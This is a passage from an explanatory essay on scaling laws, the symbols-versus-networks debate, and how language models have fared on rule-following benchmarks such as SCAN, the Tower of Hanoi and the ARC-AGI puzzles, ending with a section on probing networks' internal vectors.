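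Even convolution later turned out to be partly unnecessary. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that by 2020, image models based on the transformer had become competitive with the best alternatives, mainly through larger models and more data. Vision transformers typically cut a picture into patches and apply the same weights to each patch, so they keep some of the assumption built into convolution.

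Brooks's other objections are about the resources training needs. He notes that networks may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, that Moore's law is slowing down, and that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. These are good reasons to want more efficient methods, and the first matters a lot if AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, but they don't show that large-scale training will fail. On price, Gwern argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, cost a lot for a machine-learning experiment but little by the standards of governments or big business.

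### The scaling hypothesis

Sutton's history doesn't explain why predicting text, of all things, should lead to general intelligence. Gwern's essay, a response to GPT-3, offers an explanation.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which was 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, yet it could learn tasks such as arithmetic, translation and unscrambling anagrams from a few examples in its input, without further changes to its parameters. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and stresses that nobody designed GPT-3 to do it.

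Gwern took this as support for a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. This version holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will develop because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern attributes a weaker version to the AI company DeepMind, which also expected to need large-scale training but thought researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

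The central argument is about what a network has left to learn as its predictions improve. Gwern measures the error in bits per character. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to specify each character, and a better predictor needs fewer. The figures are rough:

| What the model has picked up | Error, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Some letters are common, and spaces come every five or so characters | about 5 |
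| Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work | 3–4 |
| Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | just under 3 |
| How words combine, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| What people know when they guess the next letter | about 0.7 |

A language model's early gains in predicting text are large and easy, because letter frequencies help with every character. Later gains come from abilities that help only occasionally. Anyone would notice the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", but a model that always gets such pronouns right improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. The model must then learn to avoid errors like having a dead character speak, or expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer. Gwern argues that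 once a model has learned the regularities of spelling and grammar, it can improve further only by modelling what the text is about.

A network could memorise sums instead, and Gwern expects it to do so at first. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and Gwern estimates that a network could probably store that many sums in the space an addition procedure would take. But there are a trillion ways to add two numbers below a million. With enough varied examples, a mechanism that actually adds takes up less of the network than a list and makes fewer errors, so training should eventually favour it. The argument from systematicity treated this weakness of lists as a reason to favour symbols, but Gwern uses it to argue that a network will learn something better than a list without anyone designing it.

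Gwern had doubts about this argument, saying it "feels too much like a magic trick". Perfect prediction might require understanding, but a real network might never come close to perfect prediction. It might need more text than exists, keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or have an architecture that can't represent abstractions. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, because its error had fallen about as much as earlier trends predicted and it had gained unexpected abilities.

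The argument is sound in principle for a perfect predictor of unlimited, varied text, but weaker for a network with a finite training set. Marcus's copying networks got every training example right but failed to learn the rule, because of a gap in the data. A huge, varied body of text fills many such gaps, but the argument can't show that it fills all the ones that matter.

### What scaling laws predict

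The trends that impressed Gwern are called scaling laws. A widely used one has this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6.
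- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite.
- A and a describe the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for having finite data.

Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure their losses, and choose the five constants that best match those losses, rather than deriving the constants from a theory of language. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program takes a grid of starting guesses (4,500 in the original version), adjusts each one to reduce the mismatch, and keeps the best result. Researchers choose the range of the grid by rule of thumb.

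Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 of the original data points and got noticeably different constants. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the original fit had suffered from problems with the optimiser and from rounding. The refit is:

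L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, so the second term is 482.01/1,350, or 0.357. D^0.3658 is about 5,863, so the third term is 2085.43/5,863, or 0.356. Adding the first term, 1.817, gives a loss of 2.530. Each later row of the table multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by ten, which takes about 100 times as much computation. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the right token (strictly, the geometric mean).

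| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 14.2% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 15.3% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 1.817 | 16.2% |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.40, the next by 0.18, and the one after that by 0.08. So the formula predicts that the loss will keep falling, but that each further reduction will take much more computation. Because a and b are nearly equal, the formula also implies that developers should increase the model and the data at roughly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in various ways and found that this conclusion still held.

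The forecasts for very large models are less certain, because the largest models in the 2022 experiments had only about 16 billion parameters. The original constants and the refit give nearly the same forecast for the small model above, 2.531 and 2.530, but for the model with a trillion parameters they give 1.795 and 1.878. That difference is larger than the gain from the last hundredfold increase in computation.

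#### Loss is not ability

The formula has no term for abilities such as arithmetic or planning. Loss is an average over every token, including the easy ones, so a drop of 0.08 could reflect slightly better guesses about commas or a new ability to follow an argument. In 2020 Gwern asked what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody who did. Abilities can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

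E is also not the human level. The experiments behind it included no people, and it would be above zero even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know in advance what name a novelist will choose. E also depends on the text, how it is split into tokens, and the fit, so it rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants.

Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits per character comes from human performance, but it is a rough benchmark. In 1951, the information theorist Claude Shannon asked people to guess upcoming letters and could only narrow the figure to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A model might also match the human average by remembering far more names and quotations than anyone could, while still reasoning worse than most people. Gwern argues that a model that predicted every string as well as a person would have to understand the text. This is much more convincing than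 the same claim about a model that matched people only on average.

### Building what nobody understands

A developer can use a scaling law to plan a training run without knowing what the network will learn or how it will work inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised this approach well before it succeeded. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky told him that the man's ignorance couldn't be what made them work. He added that someone who knows only that birds magically fly will struggle to build a flying machine because they need the concept of lift.

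Yudkowsky then lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain.
2. Wait for the internet to become complex enough.
3. Program in a vast number of common-sense facts.
4. Copy a human brain part by part.
5. Simulate evolution on a huge scale.

The third is a symbolic project, so the criticism applies to both sides of the older debate. In another post a few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky called the choice between logical and connectionist AI a false dichotomy. He argued that the failure of logic programs was no evidence for neural networks, because there are countless other ways to build an AI. He doubted that traditional symbolic AI would produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He noted that neural networks had not produced it in 30 years either, but said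 this alone didn't support any conclusion.

Some readers think Yudkowsky wrongly predicted in these posts that neural networks wouldn't work. He says that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed with enough resources, but pointedly doesn't say this about neural networks. He also compares AI researchers to alchemists, who made little progress until scientists understood chemistry.

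Others think he was only attacking bad reasons for confidence. Right after the list, he says the belief that one can build AI without understanding intelligence is "not necessarily false". He also worried about safety because he thought people who built an AI this way couldn't predict that it would do anything good.

The second reading fits the wording better, as neither post states that neural networks will fail. But someone who trusted Yudkowsky in 2008 would have expected much less from scaling than it delivered, and his later remarks suggest that he had expected less too. In a written discussion with Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the "Dario viewpoint", a reference to Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 and was an early believer in scaling. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought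 this technology would get. In a TED talk the same year, he predicted that companies scaling up AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

Yudkowsky still thinks intelligence is understandable. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends this view partly on the ground that scientists have a poor record when they declare things beyond explanation. Another page on the site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who in 2024 thought it accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and says that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions.

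These admissions weaken the 2008 argument as a claim about what people can build, because the same companies had built the most capable AI systems in the world. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, had already objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work although people don't understand them. The flight analogy also partly works against Yudkowsky. The Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke held it up. But they knew that fires lift things, much as AI developers know that more data and larger models lower the loss, and that was enough to keep experimenting. None of this weakens the argument as a warning about safety, because a very capable system can still do things its makers didn't expect.

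The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in a 2008 reply to Yudkowsky's post. He suggested that some systems are just a mass of details, with no powerful insight to find. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them soon are separate questions. The distinction matters because large-scale training could produce AGI before anyone has a good theory of intelligence, even if such a theory exists and would have made the job much easier.

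### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton is a critic of language models, although his bitter lesson may seem to favour them. He ends his 2019 essay by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate people by predicting what a person would say, whereas an animal or a reinforcement-learning agent predicts what will happen, acts, and finds out whether it was right.

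Sutton also said that next-token prediction doesn't give a model a goal in the outside world, so in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether its answer was good. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. If so, language models would be another case of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

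Gwern's argument suggests that Sutton distinguishes too sharply between predicting what people say and predicting what happens in the world. If a chemist has accurately reported what happened when two substances were mixed, then predicting the next words of the report means predicting the result of the experiment. The two tasks differ where people are mistaken or have written nothing down, and there an agent that can run the experiment has a clear advantage. Gwern didn't expect text prediction to be sufficient on its own either, and in 2020 imagined reinforcement-learning agents built on large models of text and video.

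Patel similarly suggested in the interview that imitation could give a model a starting point for learning from experience. Reasoning models already work somewhat like this, because they first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning, which can favour approaches that no person would have used. Sutton was not persuaded, because he wanted an agent that keeps learning throughout its life, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before people use it.

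## Do neural networks still fail at following rules?

Since 2017, researchers have published tests meant to show that neural networks imitate their training data without learning the rules behind it. Networks failed each test at first, and later networks usually did much better. But the failures had different causes, and some had little to do with rules.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

SCAN is a set of about 20,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. The right answer to "jump twice", for example, is JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN to test recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual choice for language before the transformer. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in three ways:

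| What the network had to do in the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carry out commands picked at random from the whole set | 99.8% |
| Carry out commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on commands that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Use "jump" in longer commands, after seeing it only on its own | 1.2% |

In the "jump" experiment, the training set included "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", so a person would have no trouble with "jump twice". Lake and Baroni point out that a person who learns an invented adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in endless new sentences. They thought that networks' inability to do this was probably one reason networks need so much training data.

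The networks' mistake was consistent with their training data, in which "jump" never appeared with another word. A network that treated "jump" as a complete command therefore got every training example right. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes this as memorising a real bias in the training set. Marcus's copying networks had done the same thing when they learned that the last digit is always 0.

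The 2019 paper also tested a new network in which one part handles the meaning of each word separately and another part handles word order. This network did much better on "jump". Its designers had built in an assumption about what to treat alike, as the designers of convolutional networks do, but not a rule for "twice".

It was also unclear how much SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) ran the task in reverse, from actions back to commands, and found that networks that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks had to combine familiar words in new ways, as in "jump around right". They behaved considerably more systematically there, but not enough to convince the researchers that they had learned the rules. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors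 had no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules either.

Lake and Baroni later removed most of the "jump" problem themselves by changing the training instead of the network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they gave a transformer a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up vocabulary. In one task "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", and in the next both words would mean something else. Memorising meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network can do well only by working out the words from the few examples that come with each task and then combining them.

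People and the network both gave the systematic answer to puzzles of this kind about four times in five, and the network made some of the same mistakes as people. With similar training on SCAN, its error rate on new uses of a word fell below 1%. It still failed on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than those in its training data.

Lake and Baroni present this result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It is a good answer to the claim that networks can't be systematic, since the network had no built-in symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why minds are generally systematic, and this network was systematic because Lake and Baroni designed practice tasks that rewarded it. Ordinary text may offer some of the same practice, since writers often introduce a new word and then keep using it.

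LLMs came to handle the longer commands too. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 just 14 examples and a prompt that had it break each command into shorter ones. It got at least 99% of the commands right on every split of the data, compared with 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The prompt supplied the strategy, and SCAN may have been in the model's training data. Still, the researchers did not change any weights, so the model could already apply "twice" to whatever verb it was given, if prompted to work in small enough steps.

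### Word problems with irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Apple researchers, tested whether LLMs understand the school mathematics problems they answer well. The researchers turned 100 questions from a popular test, GSM8K, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A system that has learned the rule behind a question should do equally well on every version, because the rule's variables can take any value.

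Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers in the questions changed, and their scores varied between batches of versions. They also did worse as the researchers added steps. The best models were less affected. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original questions and the new versions.

Adding a remark that sounds relevant but isn't had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores on problems like this fell by up to 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

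The researchers concluded that models were matching patterns from training instead of reasoning logically. That explanation seems right but incomplete for the kiwi problem. School problems rarely include an unnecessary number, so using every number usually works. But a model that answers 185 has matched each number to the right quantity and done the arithmetic correctly. Its mistake was to subtract the smaller kiwis, as if size affected the count. No rule of arithmetic determines whether to subtract them, so a calculator could not have helped.

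### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a better test of plain rule-following, because the rule is simple and complete. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. So if M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2^n − 1. A program a few lines long can solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

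In June 2025, another Apple team used it and three similar puzzles to test reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared models that write out long chains of reasoning with versions of the same models that don't, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

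In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the performance of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around ten disks. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Past a certain puzzle size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper interprets the collapse as a fundamental limit on what such models can do.

However, a solution counted as correct only if every move was right, and small error rates add up quickly over a long solution. The last column of this table shows how often a model would succeed if it got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

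| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

A sharp collapse doesn't show that a model lacks the rule, since it could have learned the rule and still make occasional mistakes. The models in the experiment must have made mistakes on more than 0.1% of moves, because at 99.9% accuracy per move they would still have solved the ten-disk puzzle about a third of the time. At 99.5%, they would have solved it less than 1% of the time.

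A reply appeared within days. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which was written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus according to its human co-author, makes three main objections:

- Long solutions run into limits on how much a model can write, and the scoring treated an answer cut short as a failure to reason.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail.
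- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is long but repetitive, while a short river-crossing puzzle can require much more searching.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and the Apple team's results support the objection about length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The objection about output limits is convincing for 15 disks but less so for ten. The ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the models were allowed 64,000.

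*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports that several models wrote correct programs for solving the 15-disk puzzle when asked, and uses this result to distinguish knowing a procedure from carrying it out. The distinction is important, but such programs are common online, so a model could have reproduced one from memory.

A result from November 2025 suggests that the main difficulty was carrying out the procedure. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the procedure and asked it for only one move per call. For each move, software sampled answers until one was three votes ahead.

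This kind of voting is very effective if errors are independent. Suppose the model is wrong 0.1% of the time. The chance of the wrong answer getting three votes ahead before the right one does is about 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%. The network could apply the rule to positions it had never seen, but it needed an outside system to track the position and catch errors. The grandparent program described earlier needs no such help, because it does the same thing every time.

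### Puzzles designed to resist memorising

The rules in SCAN, school mathematics and the Tower of Hanoi could all have been put in the training data. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, first published in 2019, to avoid this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, usually three to five, and must work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, red lines act as mirrors, and the solver has to draw the reflections of some light-blue diamonds. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

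Each task has its own rule, so learning one rule doesn't reveal the next. Official scores come from hidden tasks. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so a system gains little from training on a lot of text. People find the tasks easy, though not trivial. Vahdati and colleagues report that an average online worker solves 77% of the public tasks in the first version, while the 100% often quoted for humans is the combined score of a group.

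The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark stayed difficult for an unusually long time. According to ARC Prize, developers scaled up base LLMs 50,000-fold over five years with little effect on the scores. Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when systems began to do much more computation on each puzzle. Some adjusted their weights using the puzzle's own examples, and others wrote out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did very well at the end of that year, at a cost of about $4,500 per task.

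In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, under the heading "Scale is Not Enough". Its tasks combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt said that LLMs without reasoning training scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits. The best verified score was 54% by the end of 2025 and about 85% by February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

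So large-scale training worked without anyone building in the concept of a mirror, once it included reinforcement learning for reasoning and the models had time to reason. Making language models bigger was not enough by itself. This supports claim (a), that designers need not build symbols in, but is less favourable to the idea that predicting text will do everything.

These scores may also overstate how well models handle new problems. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta when given a puzzle as a plain table of numbers. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. ARC Prize thinks this has helped models with the hidden tasks, which resemble the public ones, but can't tell how much.

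Vahdati and colleagues point out that when ARC-AGI-2 came out, symbolic programs, hybrids and neural networks all scored between a third and a half of what they had on the first version. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in combining rules, but the scores of late 2026 have made that conclusion outdated. The drop does still show that a system with built-in symbols could have just as much trouble as one without them.

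### AlexNot, a program with no neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a 2026 program that Case and Danger built to find out what deep learning is missing. AlexNot shows how far symbols alone can get on ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot treats each puzzle as a search for a program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It favours programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that make few errors. A program that lists every cell makes no errors but is very long, so it ranks below "reflect everything in the red line". AlexNot keeps many candidate programs at once, changes the promising ones and tests them again, in a process modelled on evolution. Hand-written pattern-matchers for things like symmetry and counting guide the search. Its designers therefore supplied the basic concepts, and the search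 found how to combine them.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per task. The top three entries in the 2025 contest, all based on neural networks, scored 24%, 17% and 13% on hidden tasks, and the winner cost about $0.20 per task. These scores are only loosely comparable with AlexNot's because anyone can study the public tasks. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning network, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either alone, although the scores may not all come from the same set of tasks.

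By comparison, CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 parameters, gets about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, it starts from random weights, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and looks for the shortest description of the examples. Built-in concepts therefore seem to be a real advantage when a system has very little computation and no outside data.

But AlexNot's score is far below GPT-6.2's 95.8%. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, which implies that human knowledge helps most when computation is scarce. The comparison is unfair, though, because nobody has spent a frontier lab's budget on AlexNot. Case and Danger want hybrids rather than a return to purely symbolic AI, and they value symbolic programs mainly because such programs are cheap and people can read them.

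### ARC-AGI-3 and the importance of memory

In the third version, released in 2026, the puzzles are games, and a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs.

The best models did terribly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize went through 160 recorded games and found three common problems:

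- The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game Opus saw that one button turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined these to reproduce the target picture.
- They mistook the game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.
- They won a level for the wrong reason. Opus completed a level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, and then got stuck on the next level, where that belief led it astray.

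These are failures to find the rule. Opus applied its mistaken theory quite consistently. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to wrong theories, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but didn't commit to it.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, depending on how ARC Prize's software handled the model's memory. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the setup.

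| Model | Date (2026) | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's own memory handling | 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | Not named | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | Not named | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | Not named | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not named | 97.7% |
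| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Not named | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | Not named | 100% |

The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its run with OpenAI's memory handling, not its standard run. The November scores near 100% probably also used the developers' own memory handling. If so, comparing them directly with GPT-5.5's 0.43% would be misleading. Astra's 62.7% is the fair comparison with GPT-5.5, and it is still a very large improvement in a few months.

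In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It loses the reasoning behind them, rather like a person who has to play a long game with no memory except a notepad. OpenAI's setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts when the record gets too long. (ARC Prize can't see this preserved reasoning, so it doesn't know what form it takes.)

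Memory made even more difference when Astra used little reasoning effort. The same network scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize also found that, on games Astra solved in both setups, preserving its reasoning nearly halved the number of tokens it used, because it could build on earlier work. Most of Astra's failures in the standard setup therefore came from losing track of what it had worked out rather than failing to work it out.

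A good memory doesn't help a model that can't discover the rules, though. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore be good at working out a rule from prepared examples and still be very bad at deciding what to try when it has none.

#### Astra's notes and its use of actions

The algebraic shorthand in Astra's notes is the closest thing in these tests to the explicit rules that defenders of symbols had in mind. In one game, some notes were plans for moving numbered mechanisms, such as "extend8 to3", and others listed the coordinates of each operation's control. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time and the player's position, load and direction.

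Operations such as "extend" work like rules with variables, because Astra could apply the same one to mechanism 8 or mechanism 10. ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Nobody taught Astra this notation for these games, but it certainly had plenty of algebra and computer code to learn from.

Astra also learned the games with little experimentation. With its reasoning preserved, it beat the median person on nearly every level and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median among those who completed each level. Once the leading models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people, or better. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could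 solve.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Each version measures part of the gap between people and AI, and when models close one part, ARC Prize looks for another. Chollet considers AGI to have arrived when it becomes impossible to make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Another reason is that the games, unlike much real work, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should solve the games in the standard setup, using only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra's score of 62.7% in that setup leaves room for improvement. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

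### What still goes wrong

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one try per task without help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people.

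The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is not the same as doing 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

Newer models still did not meet Epoch's standard for employees in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. In the October round, the leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended tasks that needed judgement, such as designing experiments and interpreting the results.

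One of Astra's mistakes in that round was to misread an experiment it ran on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it reported this as an important finding about those models' abilities. Astra's programs had run as written, but it didn't suspect that it might have caused the strange result itself. Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake in its worst graphic, which crammed in too much information to be readable, although Epoch had provided many examples of its style.

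Both mistakes look different from the failure on "jump twice", where the network could not apply a known rule to a new item. Astra could presumably have stated the principle that an experimenter should check the setup before interpreting the results, but it failed to recognize that the principle applied here. A symbolic program might enforce such a check, but only if someone anticipated the problem and wrote the check, and people can't do that for every kind of mistake.

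Epoch's test is small and comes from a single workplace. It also leaves out some of what models can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But other evidence supports its result. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks in a test built around projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, messages and other files. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are harder to describe than before, because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts.

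Even in games with fixed rules, strategy is now the hardest part for the best models. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of its runs at Slay the Spire, a computer card game, at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty it wins 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The rules are much the same at both levels, but at the harder one, poor decisions do more damage many turns later.

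Learning from repeated practice was another weakness until recently. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. A few months later, Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

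## Do trained networks form symbols inside?

A network's answers, including written notes like Astra's, show what it can do but not how it does it. To test claim (b), that a trained network contains no symbols, researchers have to look at the vectors it computes between its input and its output. If a model's weights are public, they can read and change any of these vectors, which is rarely practical with a human brain.

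### Reading and changing a network's vectors

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from another network's vectors. For example, they might collect the network's vectors for thousands of sentences and train a probe to identify the subject of each. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information.

A successful probe proves little about how the network works. The network may contain the information without ever using it. The probe may also work out some of the structure itself. McCoy and colleagues trained probes to write out a sentence's grammatical structure from the single vector for its full stop. Other tests suggested that this vector mostly records the order of the words, so the probes may have learned to work out the grammar from word order.

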